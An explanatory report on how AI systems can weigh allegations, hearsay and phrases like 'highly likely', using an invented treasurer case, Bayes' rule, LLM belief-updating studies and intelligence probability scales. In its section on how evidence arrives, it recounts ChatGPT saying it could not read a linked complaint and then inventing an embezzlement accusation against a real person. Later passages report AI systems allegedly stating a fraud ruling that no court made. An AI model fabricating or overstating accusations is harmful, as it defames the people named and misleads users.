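# How AI systems should weigh allegations, hearsay and claims called "highly likely"

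## What hedged evidence is and how it reaches a language model

Hedged evidence is information that its source does not fully vouch for. A newspaper reports that a minister "allegedly" took a bribe, or a government agency judges it "highly likely" that a foreign state was behind an attack. Much of what people know about disputed events comes in this form, as does much of what reaches a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a program learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text, and it answers a question by producing a continuation piece by piece. When the question concerns a disputed event, the answer has to draw on statements that vary widely in reliability. Most of them deserve some weight, but few amount to proof.

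### The case of the town treasurer

This report uses one invented case throughout. A small town discovers that $40,000 is missing from its accounts. A former colleague of the town treasurer alleges that she took it, but does not say how he knows. A local news site repeats the allegation. An investigator hired by the town spends some weeks reviewing the bank records and writes that it is "highly likely" that the treasurer stole the money. An audit then finds that the money left in eleven payments with no invoices behind them, but does not identify who ordered the payments.

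A user now asks a language model, "Did the treasurer steal the money?" The record is not strong enough to support either "yes" or "no." "Nobody knows" may be accurate, but it leaves out what the user wanted to hear about. The evidence is also stronger for some parts of the question than for others. The audit established that the money left the accounts without proper paperwork. It is less clear whether anyone took it dishonestly, and the audit does not address whether the treasurer was that person. The right answer also depends on the date, because a model that answers in the week of the allegation has much less evidence than one that answers after the audit.

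### The terms

| Term | Meaning | A sentence from the case |
|---|---|---|
| Contested fact | A factual question that has a true answer, but on which the available evidence is incomplete or in dispute | "Did the treasurer take the money?" |
| Hedge | A word or phrase that lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim | "The treasurer may have taken the money." |
| Evidential marker | Wording that says where a claim comes from | "According to a former colleague, the treasurer took the money." |
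| Verbal probability | A likelihood given in words | "It is highly likely that the treasurer took the money." |
| Allegation | A claim that someone did something, which a party makes before any body able to decide it has tested it | "She took it," says the former colleague. |
| Finding | A conclusion that a court, inquiry, audit or similar body reaches after testing evidence against a stated standard | "The money left in eleven payments with no invoices behind them." |
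| Hearsay | A claim that someone passes on without having observed what it describes (the everyday sense, looser than the legal one) | "A former colleague told us that the treasurer took the money," writes the news site. |

The labels overlap. "Allegedly" points to a source and also lowers the writer's commitment to the claim, and the investigator's "highly likely" is both a hedge and a verbal probability. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) sort such expressions by their effect on a claim, and an evidential marker can either strengthen or weaken it. For example, "according to the audit" strengthens a claim, while "I heard" usually weakens it. They also distinguish markers that cite a source from those that leave it vague, such as "they said". A reader who knows that a claim comes from a former colleague can ask how the colleague knows, which isn't possible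 when the only source given is "people are saying".

A sentence can also convey a contested claim without asserting it. Verbs such as "know" and "realize", which linguists call factive, presuppose the truth of what follows them. Someone who asks "When did the town realize that the treasurer took the money?" takes the theft for granted.

According to the philosopher Peter van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, a speaker who says flatly "The treasurer took the money" signals that he knows it, and a hedge cancels that signal. The hedge shows that the speaker's position falls short of knowledge, and "probably" marks a position closer to knowledge than "it is possible that" does. A hedge entitles the hearer only to a weaker attitude, such as thinking the theft likely instead of believing outright that it happened, and it leaves the speaker with less to answer for if the claim is false.

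That lighter burden gives people a motive to hedge that has nothing to do with the evidence. A news site may print "allegedly" because its lawyer insisted, even if the reporter has seen the bank records. Some theorists have proposed that the purpose of hedging is this kind of self-protection. Van Elswyk disagrees because he thinks such a practice survives only if hearers benefit too. If hedges only shielded speakers, hearers would have reason to suspect deception and little reason to respond to hedged claims. He thinks the purpose of hedging is to warn hearers about risk. He accepts that people also hedge strategically, but argues that this deprives their hearers of grounds for a firmer belief. The news site's "allegedly" can therefore reflect either thin evidence or a nervous lawyer, and readers have to look to the rest of the article to tell which.

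The meaning of "I think" also depends on the question being answered. If a councillor asks the investigator, "Who took the money?" and he replies, "I think the treasurer did," he is tentatively claiming that the treasurer took it. If the councillor had asked, "Who do you think took it?", the same reply would be an unhedged report of what he believes, and that report could be true even if the treasurer is innocent.

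### Truth, certainty and grounds

A claim's truth, how certain its speaker sounds, and how good the speaker's grounds are can be easy to confuse. Truth depends only on what happened to the money, not on what anyone says about it. For the other two, *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) adopts a useful distinction from linguistics between evidence, the source or justification behind a statement, and commitment, the speaker's degree of confidence. Evidence may be direct or indirect, and commitment ranges from full support for a claim to neutrality. In the paper's example, someone who says that a lost book "may be" under the sofa means that the available evidence allows for this, while someone who says that it "has to be" there claims strong evidence and rules out every other place.

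In the treasurer case, the speaker who sounds surer has less evidence. The colleague commits himself fully but offers no grounds, while the investigator has read the bank records and still hedges. A listener who ranks the two by how sure they sound will trust the colleague more, even though the investigator has better grounds. Good grounds do not guarantee truth either, since the records may point to the treasurer only because somebody else used her password. The colleague may also happen to be right, despite having no grounds. If a councillor declares that the treasurer "has to have" done it, he implies that he has excluded everyone else with access to the account. If he has not, he is claiming more than his evidence supports, even if she is guilty.

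A model's answer is also a statement of this kind. A model could be wrong to tell a user "The treasurer stole the money" on the evidence available at the time, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

### How the evidence arrives

A claim can first reach a model during training, before anyone uses it. The developer runs the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books and other text, and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. If the collection includes the news site's article, some trace of it may remain in the parameters, but the model has no copy of the article in which to check the byline or date. If the collection ends after the allegation but before the audit, the model learns nothing about the audit from training.

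Everything else reaches the model while it is in use, through its context, the text available to it as it composes an answer. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists among the contents of the context the developer's instructions, the history of the conversation and external data. The context also includes the user's message. The user may paste in the investigator's letter with its hedges intact, or may write, "Now that the treasurer has stolen our money, can the town get it back?", which presents a contested claim as a settled fact.

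Retrieved documents enter the context when the system searches the web or a store of files and loads what it finds. They come with clues beyond their wording, and Anthropic mentions file names, folder positions and timestamps as signals that help a model decide how to use a file. In the treasurer case, a timestamp shows whether an article's writer could have known about the audit.

When a task is too long for a single context, the system may condense the conversation into a summary and continue from that, or the model may write notes to a file and read them later. Anthropic offers a memory tool whose files persist from one conversation to the next. A model might read the note "treasurer: theft highly likely" weeks later, when the audit is out, and find no mention of the investigator. Developers also divide large jobs among several models. According to Anthropic, one of these models may read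 tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) and return a summary that is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. For the model that receives it, the summary is hearsay in the everyday sense, because it is another model's account of documents the recipient has not seen.

How a claim reaches a language model can make a large difference to the model's answer. According to the think tank AEI, the website editor Frederick Riehl pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT in May 2023 and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the same complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents on the internet, but after two more attempts it produced a summary anyway, in which the plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, accused Mark Walters of embezzling its money. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) adds that ChatGPT described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief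 financial officer. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the summary was untrue. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and the court granted summary judgment to OpenAI. The complaint contained no allegation against Walters, so ChatGPT had invented one rather than overstated it. Checking how firmly a source states its claims does not prevent this kind of error.

Where the sources exist, they may disagree, and the model has to reconcile them in a single answer. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict. First, text in the context may contradict what the model learned in training, as when the model learned the news story and the user pastes in the audit. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) gives newer information as a common cause of such conflicts. Second, two documents in the context may contradict each other. Third, the model may have learned inconsistent information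 in training, so that it gives incompatible answers to "Did the treasurer steal the money?" and "Is the treasurer innocent?"

Hedged statements contradict each other less often than they seem to. "A colleague alleges that the treasurer took the money" and "The audit names nobody" can both be true, so a model does not need to pick one and discard the other. Combining them is harder, and requires some measure of how strongly each statement favours one answer over the other, usually called the likelihood ratio.

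### Two opposite errors

When a user reports that a colleague accused the treasurer of stealing money, a model can treat the speculation as proof and tell the user that she stole it. It can also ignore the weak evidence and reply that there is no reason to suspect her because nobody has proved anything.

Treating speculation as proof harms the person accused. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, filed a complaint against Sergii Grybniak, the founder of a blockchain company. The complaint alleged an unregistered and fraudulent sale of crypto tokens that raised about 600,000 dollars, according to the SEC's *Sergii “Sergey” Grybniak and Opporty International, Inc* (2025). The court found in 2024 that the sale was unregistered. Grybniak later consented to a final judgment that included a 100,000 dollar penalty, "without admitting or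 denying" the allegations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) explains that the court had not decided the fraud claim and had only refused to rule in his favour before trial, because the material facts were in genuine dispute.

Grybniak has sued Google and X, claiming that their AI systems told users a federal court ruling had held him responsible for securities fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, examined a sample of the alleged output and judged the attribution to the SEC correct but the attribution to a court apparently wrong. Grybniak's claims are also allegations, and no court has yet established what the systems wrote or how they harmed him. Still, such an error is clearly harmful, because far more people will discount a regulator's accusation, which comes from one side of a dispute, than a judge's ruling. The SEC's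 announcement may contribute to the error, since its headline refers to a final judgment "for Unregistered and Misleading ICO" (an ICO, or initial coin offering, is a sale of this type) and only the text below distinguishes allegations from findings.

Ignoring weak evidence harms the people whom checking it would have protected. Human officials made this mistake with Bernard Madoff, who for years ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* records that one complainant sent the agency versions of his warning in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. Staff dismissed the first two entirely. The third set out about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

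The internal email thread *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting* (Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005) records some of the SEC staff's reasoning about the third version. Peter Lamore, an SEC staff member, wrote that these were "basically the same allegations we have heard before", that the complainant, Harry Markopolos, wanted to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud, and that he was on "a fishing expedition". Repetition and self-interest are fair reasons to discount a source, but Lamore was wrong about which allegation would serve Markopolos's self-interest. In the message that opened the thread, Markopolos noted that the SEC's reward applied only to insider-trading theories, yet he rated a Ponzi scheme, which on that reading would earn him nothing, as the likelier explanation.

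The scheme went on to affect thousands of investors, and Madoff probably stole billions of dollars. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* quotes the inspector general's later conclusion that, with proper follow-up from June 1992 onwards, the SEC could have uncovered the scheme "well before Madoff confessed". Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, since regulators also receive complaints that come to nothing. Markopolos's letter was not enough to convict Madoff, but the SEC did not need that much evidence to check his trading. According to *SEC investigation* (Liberto, 2009), the inspector general found that a simple inquiry to one of several third parties would have shown at once that Madoff was not trading in the volumes he claimed. Investigators even asked for his account number at the independent clearinghouse that could have confirmed this, but they never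 followed up.

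## How much a hedged claim should change a belief

A reader who treats an allegation as proof gives it too much weight, and one who ignores it gives it too little. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance that the claim is true for every nine that it is false. Let G be the claim that the treasurer stole the money, and let E be a new piece of evidence. Then:

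P(G | E) / P(not G | E) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | not G)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds after the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

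Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the treasurer is guilty. If she is guilty, the chance that her former colleague would accuse her is 40%, because many colleagues notice nothing or keep quiet. If she is innocent, the chance is 5%, because a few colleagues bear grudges or make mistakes. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any others. The likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 5%, or 8, so the accusation raises the odds of guilt from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%.

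Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 towns like this one, 100 treasurers are guilty, and 40 of them are accused. Of the 900 innocent treasurers, 45 are accused. So 40 of the 85 accused treasurers are guilty, which is 47%. A reader might conclude that this treasurer is 95% likely to be guilty because only 5% of innocent treasurers are accused, but that ignores how many innocent treasurers there are.

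Some evidence supports a theft without pointing to a thief. The town's audit found eleven payments with no invoices and did not identify who ordered them. To see what this does to the case against the treasurer, leave the allegation aside and divide "not guilty" into two possibilities, theft by someone else and a bookkeeping error:

| Explanation | Probability before the audit | Chance of the audit's finding | Probability after the audit |
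|---|---|---|---|
| The treasurer stole the money | 10% | 0.6 | 19% |
| Someone else stole it | 20% | 0.6 | 38% |
| A bookkeeping error | 70% | 0.2 | 44% |

(The last column is rounded.) The probability of a theft nearly doubles, from 30% to 56%, and the probability that the treasurer is the thief rises with it. She is still only half as likely as somebody else to be the thief, because the audit fits both explanations equally well. Citing the audit as evidence against her in particular would therefore be a mistake.

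Researchers often work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio then becomes adding the ratio's logarithm, so the same evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prior was. Some experiments on language models measure changes in belief in log-odds.

### Repeated claims and double counting

The local news site now repeats the allegation. The reader has to calculate the story's likelihood ratio given that the colleague has already spoken. If the site would have printed his accusation whether or not it was true, the story is equally probable either way, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 47%.

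A reader who mistakes the story for a second, independent accusation multiplies the odds by 8 again, which makes them 64 to 9, or 88%. If another site copies the story and the reader counts that too, the probability rises to 98%, although the only evidence is still one man's unexplained claim. This kind of circular reporting is hard to spot when the copies do not name their source.

The story would be further evidence if the site had checked the accusation itself. Suppose the editor would have published with probability 0.9 if the treasurer were guilty and 0.6 if she were innocent, because some false accusations would have failed the checks. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the probability of guilt from 47% to 57%. The 88% figure would be right if a second colleague, who had never discussed the matter with the first, had made an equally informative accusation.

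### Using another person's probability

If the investigator means 90% when he writes "highly likely" in his letter, that number is his posterior probability, so the reader can't use it as a likelihood ratio. It includes his own prior and may include evidence that the reader has already counted. The reader needs the likelihood ratio, which is the investigator's posterior odds divided by his prior odds.

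If he began at 50%, his evidence raised his odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a factor of 9. The same evidence would move a reader who began at 10% to 50%. If the town calls him in only when suspicion is already strong, he may have begun at 80%. His evidence then multiplied the odds by only 2.25, which would move the reader from 10% to 20%. If he began at 10%, like the reader, his evidence multiplied the odds by 81, and the reader should join him at 90%. The same two words in his letter could therefore justify a small change in the reader's belief or a large one, depending on where he began.

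The number is even harder to use when the evidence overlaps. Suppose that he began at 50% and that the colleague's allegation, with its ratio of 8, helped persuade him. The allegation alone would have taken him to 89%, so the bank records contributed a ratio of only 9/8. A reader who is already at 47% because of the allegation should move to 50%. A reader who multiplies by the full 9 would move to 89%, because that counts the allegation twice.

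Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, treat another person's probability as evidence whose force depends on how likely that person was to report it if the claim were true and if it were false. They regard Bayes' rule as the correct standard for anyone who has those likelihoods. For everyone else they propose a shortcut, which is to multiply the two people's odds. If one person gives a claim probability p and the other gives it q, both should end at

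pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The shortcut agrees with Bayes' rule if the chance that the other person reports q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. A report of 90% then has a likelihood ratio of 9, as it did for the investigator who started at 50%. The simplest form of the shortcut suits people who are equally reliable and whose evidence is completely independent.

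Two people who agree can both become more confident. In an example that Easwaran and colleagues discuss, two spectators watch a horse race and each thinks it 80% likely that Horse A won. Averaging their views leaves both at 80%. Multiplying their odds gives 94%, which is more sensible if each saw the finish independently, because each view confirms the other.

The shortcut of multiplying odds fails when people agree because of shared background knowledge. If two people each give a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six, each has odds of 1 to 5. Multiplying these gives 1 to 25, or about 4%, although neither person has told the other anything new. Easwaran and colleagues offer a modified rule for such cases. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on a result by the philosopher Franz Dietrich, who showed that for opinions about objective chances, multiplying odds effectively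 adds the other person's evidence to one's own. The method is therefore safe only when the reader has not already counted that evidence.

A person's reliability is different from his degree of belief, and Easwaran and colleagues point out that "reliability" is ambiguous. If the investigator accuses 90% of the guilty people he examines and 10% of the innocent ones, his accusation has a likelihood ratio of 9. If instead 90% of the people he accuses are guilty, the ratio depends on what share of the people he examines are guilty.

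The reliability of the person passing on hearsay limits how much it should change a belief. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which a language model judges which of two urns a chip came from, partly by relying on a reporter. If the reporter is truthful with probability q, the likelihood ratio of the report is at most q/(1 − q), however conclusive the reported evidence would be. A report from someone who is right 80% of the time therefore has a ratio of at most 4, which would move a 10% prior to 31%. The ratio is lower if the original evidence was weak. Suppose a document would exist with probability 0.8 if the treasurer were guilty and 0.2 if she were innocent, a ratio of 4. If a witness correctly reports whether it exists 80% of the time and says the opposite otherwise, his report that it exists has a ratio of only about 2.

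### When missing proof counts against a claim

Nobody has produced proof that the treasurer took the money. This counts in her favour only if proof would probably have turned up by now if she had taken it. Like any other evidence, missing proof has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding no proof if she is guilty divided by the chance of finding none if she is innocent.

Suppose that the auditors then examine her own accounts and the approvals for all eleven payments, and find nothing that connects her with the money. A search this thorough would find nothing with probability 0.1 if she were guilty and 0.8 if she were innocent. The second figure is below 1 because honest people sometimes leave records that look suspicious. The ratio is 1/8, which cancels the effect of the colleague's allegation, so the probability of her guilt falls from 47% back to 10%.

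A weaker search would lower the probability of guilt much less. If the auditors only checked that the invoices were filed in the right order, they might have a 75% chance of finding nothing against her if she were guilty and an 80% chance if she were innocent. Finding nothing would then lower the probability only from 47% to 45%, and if nobody had searched, it would not fall at all. Similarly, the SEC's failure to find proof against Madoff meant little because its investigators never followed up with the clearinghouse that could have supplied it.

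A language model that finds no report of the treasurer being convicted should likewise consider whether its sources would include one if there had been a conviction. If the training data ended before any trial could have taken place, the lack of a report is not evidence either way. Finding no conviction in the court's own complete records, however, would be evidence that there was none. The colleague's letter also leaves out how he knows. A witness who had seen the treasurer move the money would normally mention it, so this omission is a reason to give his accusation a lower ratio than a detailed one.

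### Probability and weight of evidence

After the allegation and the clean audit, the treasurer's probability of guilt is back at 10%, but the reader now knows much more. The probability shows which way the evidence leans, and the economist Keynes, in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, called the amount of relevant evidence behind it the weight of an argument. New evidence sometimes lowers an argument's probability, he wrote, "but it will always increase its 'weight'".

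A probability based on more evidence is harder to shift. Two people who start with no view about a coin may both put the chance of heads at 50%, one after seeing one head in two tosses and the other after seeing twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is a head, the first person moves to 60% and the second only to 51%.

Weight has a slightly different effect on a question such as the treasurer's guilt. A new piece of evidence with a ratio of 8 would move a 10% probability to 47% whether or not an audit had taken place, but the audit changes how much evidence is left to find. One look at the accounts might have changed the probability greatly before the audit, while a second look afterwards would mostly repeat the first. If a model reports only "10%", the user can't tell whether the accounts have been audited, and may need to know that to decide whether to pay for an investigation.

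### The objection that the ratios are guesses

The main objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the numbers. There are no statistics on how often former colleagues falsely accuse town treasurers, so 0.05 is a guess. Easwaran and colleagues accept much of this objection. They doubt that real people have the likelihoods the rule requires. In their example, someone introduced to a professor from a distant university has no prior expectations about that particular professor's opinions. The calculation also grows quickly. If two advisers each state probabilities for two claims in multiples of one tenth, a full treatment has to cover more than 300,000 possibilities.

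Part of the reply is that readers use a ratio whether or not they write it down, and writing it down at least lets other people dispute it. A reader who dismisses the allegation is in effect using a ratio of about 1, and a reader who believes it outright is using a very large one.

The better reply is to replace each guess with a range and see which conclusions survive. Suppose that the prior could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The chance of an accusation might be 0.3 to 0.5 if the treasurer is guilty and 0.02 to 0.15 if she is innocent. The likelihood ratio could then be as low as 2 or as high as 25:

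| Prior | Posterior if the ratio is 2 | Posterior if the ratio is 8 | Posterior if the ratio is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30% | 57% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 74% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% | 86% |

Even a range as wide as 10% to 86% rules out both errors a model might make. The allegation raises the probability in every cell, so it is wrong to say "there is no reason to suspect her." No cell reaches 90%, so "she stole it" is also unsupported. Whether she is more likely guilty than innocent depends on the guesses, so a careful answer would leave that open.

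A sensitivity check, which varies one input at a time, shows where better information would help most. With the other inputs at their original values, raising the chance of an accusation against a guilty treasurer from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the posterior only from 40% to 53%, while lowering the chance of a false accusation from 0.15 to 0.02 moves it from 23% to 69%. It would therefore be most useful to find out how readily this colleague accuses people. Reaching 90% from a prior of 10% takes a ratio of 81, so the reader would have to believe that only about one innocent treasurer in 200 would face such an accusation.

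Philosophers have also used ranges to represent weight. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends Henry Kyburg's suggestion that the imprecision of a probability can measure the weight behind it. On this approach, a wide range shows the user that the evidence is thin, which a single figure of 47% does not. A reader who double counts by treating the news story as independent evidence will still get a range that is too high at both ends.

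### Whether language models update coherently

Language models usually revise their probabilities in the right direction. In all 15 set-ups that Jhang (2026) tested in *Hearsay or Fact?*, the models' probabilities moved the right way on average after one new sentence, though in most set-ups they moved less when the sentence began "Someone said that". Jhang's data specify only the correct direction, so we cannot tell from them whether the probabilities moved far enough.

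Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, questions with known answers from collections of science, trivia and school mathematics problems. They asked each question with no evidence and then with different kinds of evidence, and recorded the models' accuracy and confidence. They measured confidence in three ways, by asking the model to state it, by reading the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and by sampling several answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo on the science questions, stated confidence and accuracy were as follows:

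| Evidence supplied | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% |
| Correct evidence | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| Correct evidence plus contradictions of half of it | 94.5% | 84.7% |
| Conflicting evidence only | 82.7% | 57.2% |
| Irrelevant evidence | 71.4% | 53.0% |

Correct evidence raised confidence, as it should. The contradictions had no visible effect, though noticing them would have given a reader reason to be less sure. Irrelevant evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should change nothing, but it reduced both confidence and accuracy. The results for conflicting evidence were inconsistent, and Kim and colleagues found a significant fall only in GPT-4o's stated confidence. On the mathematics problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

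Kim and colleagues also compared strong and weak versions of the same evidence, such as a reputable source and an anonymous online post. Strong evidence raised the models' stated confidence but did not reliably improve their answers, and the models were more accurate when given the less credible source. The probabilities the models assigned to their words did not consistently reflect the strength of the evidence.

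These results are a limited test of Bayes' rule. The confidence figure refers to whatever answer the model gives, and that answer may change after the evidence is added. A model that confidently switches to the answer the new evidence supports may be updating sensibly, even if that evidence is false. Both models also date from 2024, and GPT-4o was tested on only 200 questions from each collection.

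Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoided part of this problem by tracking fixed pairs of alternatives. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". They used the probabilities that the model assigned to pieces of text to measure how probable each author was before the evidence, how probable the evidence was given each author, and how probable each author was afterwards. The first two measurements, the model's prior and likelihoods, determine what the third, its posterior, ought to be.

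Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over 6,460 test cases, between the shift in log-odds Bayes' rule requires and the shift the model makes, so a perfect score is 1. Scores for the models in their main comparison ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the score and the logarithm of model size.

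A correlation does not show whether the shifts are the right size, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. So Imran and colleagues also measured the slope, which would be 1 for perfect updating. Every model's slope was below 1, and the highest in that comparison was 0.48. If that slope applied to the colleague's allegation, a 10% prior would rise to 23% instead of 47%. The method may partly explain the shortfall, because the evidence sentences were much less probable as text than the alternatives they were evidence about, and the slope varied with how improbable they were.

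The study covers only base models, which have not been trained to act as chatbots, and none was much larger than the Qwen model. It also tests coherence rather than accuracy, so a model that assumed colleagues never make false accusations could score perfectly and still judge an innocent treasurer guilty. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same coefficient to models playing games and found that their updating became less Bayesian as the interaction went on. In the early rounds, beliefs read from inside the models followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated.

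A sharper test compares how much a model's belief shifts with a likelihood ratio that the experimenter knows. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen and Gemma with roughly 2 billion parameters on four-choice questions. Each question came with a suggested answer and a statement of how often the source of the suggestion was right. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its suggestion has a likelihood ratio of 3r/(1 − r). The ratio is 57 for a source that is right 95% of the time. It is about 0.16 for one that is right 5% of the time, which makes the suggested answer less likely.

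The first ratio is about 360 times the second. The ratio implied by the models' actual shifts grew only about 4.3 times for Qwen and 1.5 times for Gemma between the same two sources. Both models still moved towards the suggested answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than chance, and even when it was zero. Guo and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the experiment on large models, so the result may not hold for them.

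Training can improve this behaviour. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a source contradicts the model's answer and states its own reliability. The model should switch only if that reliability exceeds the strength of its prior. After training on preferred and rejected answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model required higher reliability to switch when its prior was stronger, and it relied on the stated reliability rather than the source's prestige.

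None of these experiments measures weight, because a model's current probability does not show how much evidence it rests on. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured weight directly, using coin tosses. Nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, were given either a full record of earlier tosses or a summary of the number of heads and tails. The researchers then added new tosses and recorded how far each model's estimate moved. The less it moved, the more tosses the old belief counted as. A full record of 64 tosses and a summary of them should both count as 64.

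The nine models treated the record as worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary as worth between 9 and 151. Larger models came no closer to the correct figure. The wording of the question also mattered. The largest model treated the same summary as worth 9 tosses when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred, and 25 when asked about the next toss alone. In a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues chose records and summaries that had led a model to almost the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In five of the six models they ran on their own machines, the two estimates moved apart. In four of those five, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate from the record. In the fifth, the estimate from the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one from the summary.

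The study also included a form of hedged testimony, in which a source reported the chance of heads and the prompt gave the percentage of the source's earlier reports that had been accurate. An ideal observer would discount such a report from the start and abandon it once the tosses contradicted it. Only one of the six models did both.

Written reasoning largely removed the discrepancy between records and summaries. When three of the models worked through the problem before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form, although a model that miscounted answered from its wrong total. Li and colleagues conclude that the models recover how much evidence they have seen from the text in front of them each time, rather than storing it. Of three proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5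 weighed both forms at close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

Coin tosses are an unusually simple case because every toss counts equally and a formula gives the right answer. An allegation, an investigator's letter and an audit have no common unit, so a model cannot restore their weight by adding them up. It can still write down what each item is, where it came from and which items share a source before choosing a probability. Li and colleagues did not test whether this helps with such evidence.

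## What "likely" and "highly likely" mean in numbers

The calculation for the investigator's letter assumed that "highly likely" meant 90%, but he gave no number. If he started at 50%, his letter should move a reader from 10% to 31% if he meant 80%, or to 68% if he meant 95%. Intelligence agencies have worked on this problem for decades because they express most of their probability judgements in words, and governments act on those judgements.

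### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds they had in mind. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

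Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary by assigning odds to eleven phrases, but analysts' evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands between impossibility and certainty. They left "possible" off this scale and reserved it for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. They therefore also wanted to ban phrases like "serious possibility", in which the modifier hints at odds without giving any.

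Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that he was giving language "a bogus precision". He never persuaded the agencies to adopt the chart as a binding vocabulary. He also conceded to the poets that a writer can choose a term exactly and still have readers who do not know or care about its definition, a problem that still applies to every such scale.

### The official scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets a binding scale for them in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British analysts. The table compares both scales with Kent's chart.

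| Term | Kent, 1964 | US, ICD 203 | UK yardstick (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% to just under 100% |
| Highly likely | 87–99%, as a synonym for "almost certain" | Not on the scale; "very likely" and "highly probable" are 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | No such term; "realistic possibility" is 40% to just under 50% |
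| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Very or highly unlikely | No separate band | 5–20% | 10–20% |

The two modern scales are close at the top but differ just below the middle. An American analyst who puts an event at 42% should call it "unlikely", while a British analyst with the same estimate should call it a "realistic possibility". A reader would probably worry more about a "realistic possibility". The British scale also has gaps, so an analyst whose estimate is 78% has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely".

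"Highly likely" varies most. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives NATO's 2016 definition as more than 90%, so NATO's band starts roughly where the British one stops. It also shows that "likely" can cover a much wider range in some vocabularies than in others. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, "likely" means 66% to 100%, which includes everything that is "very likely". *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) points out that few of these official vocabularies have been tested empirically.

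Readers should therefore find out who wrote the phrase before converting it to a number. If a British intelligence assessment calls something "highly likely", 80–90% is a sound reading. The investigator in the treasurer case is a private contractor who isn't bound by any official scale, so the reader has to rely on what people ordinarily mean by the phrase.

### How much readers differ

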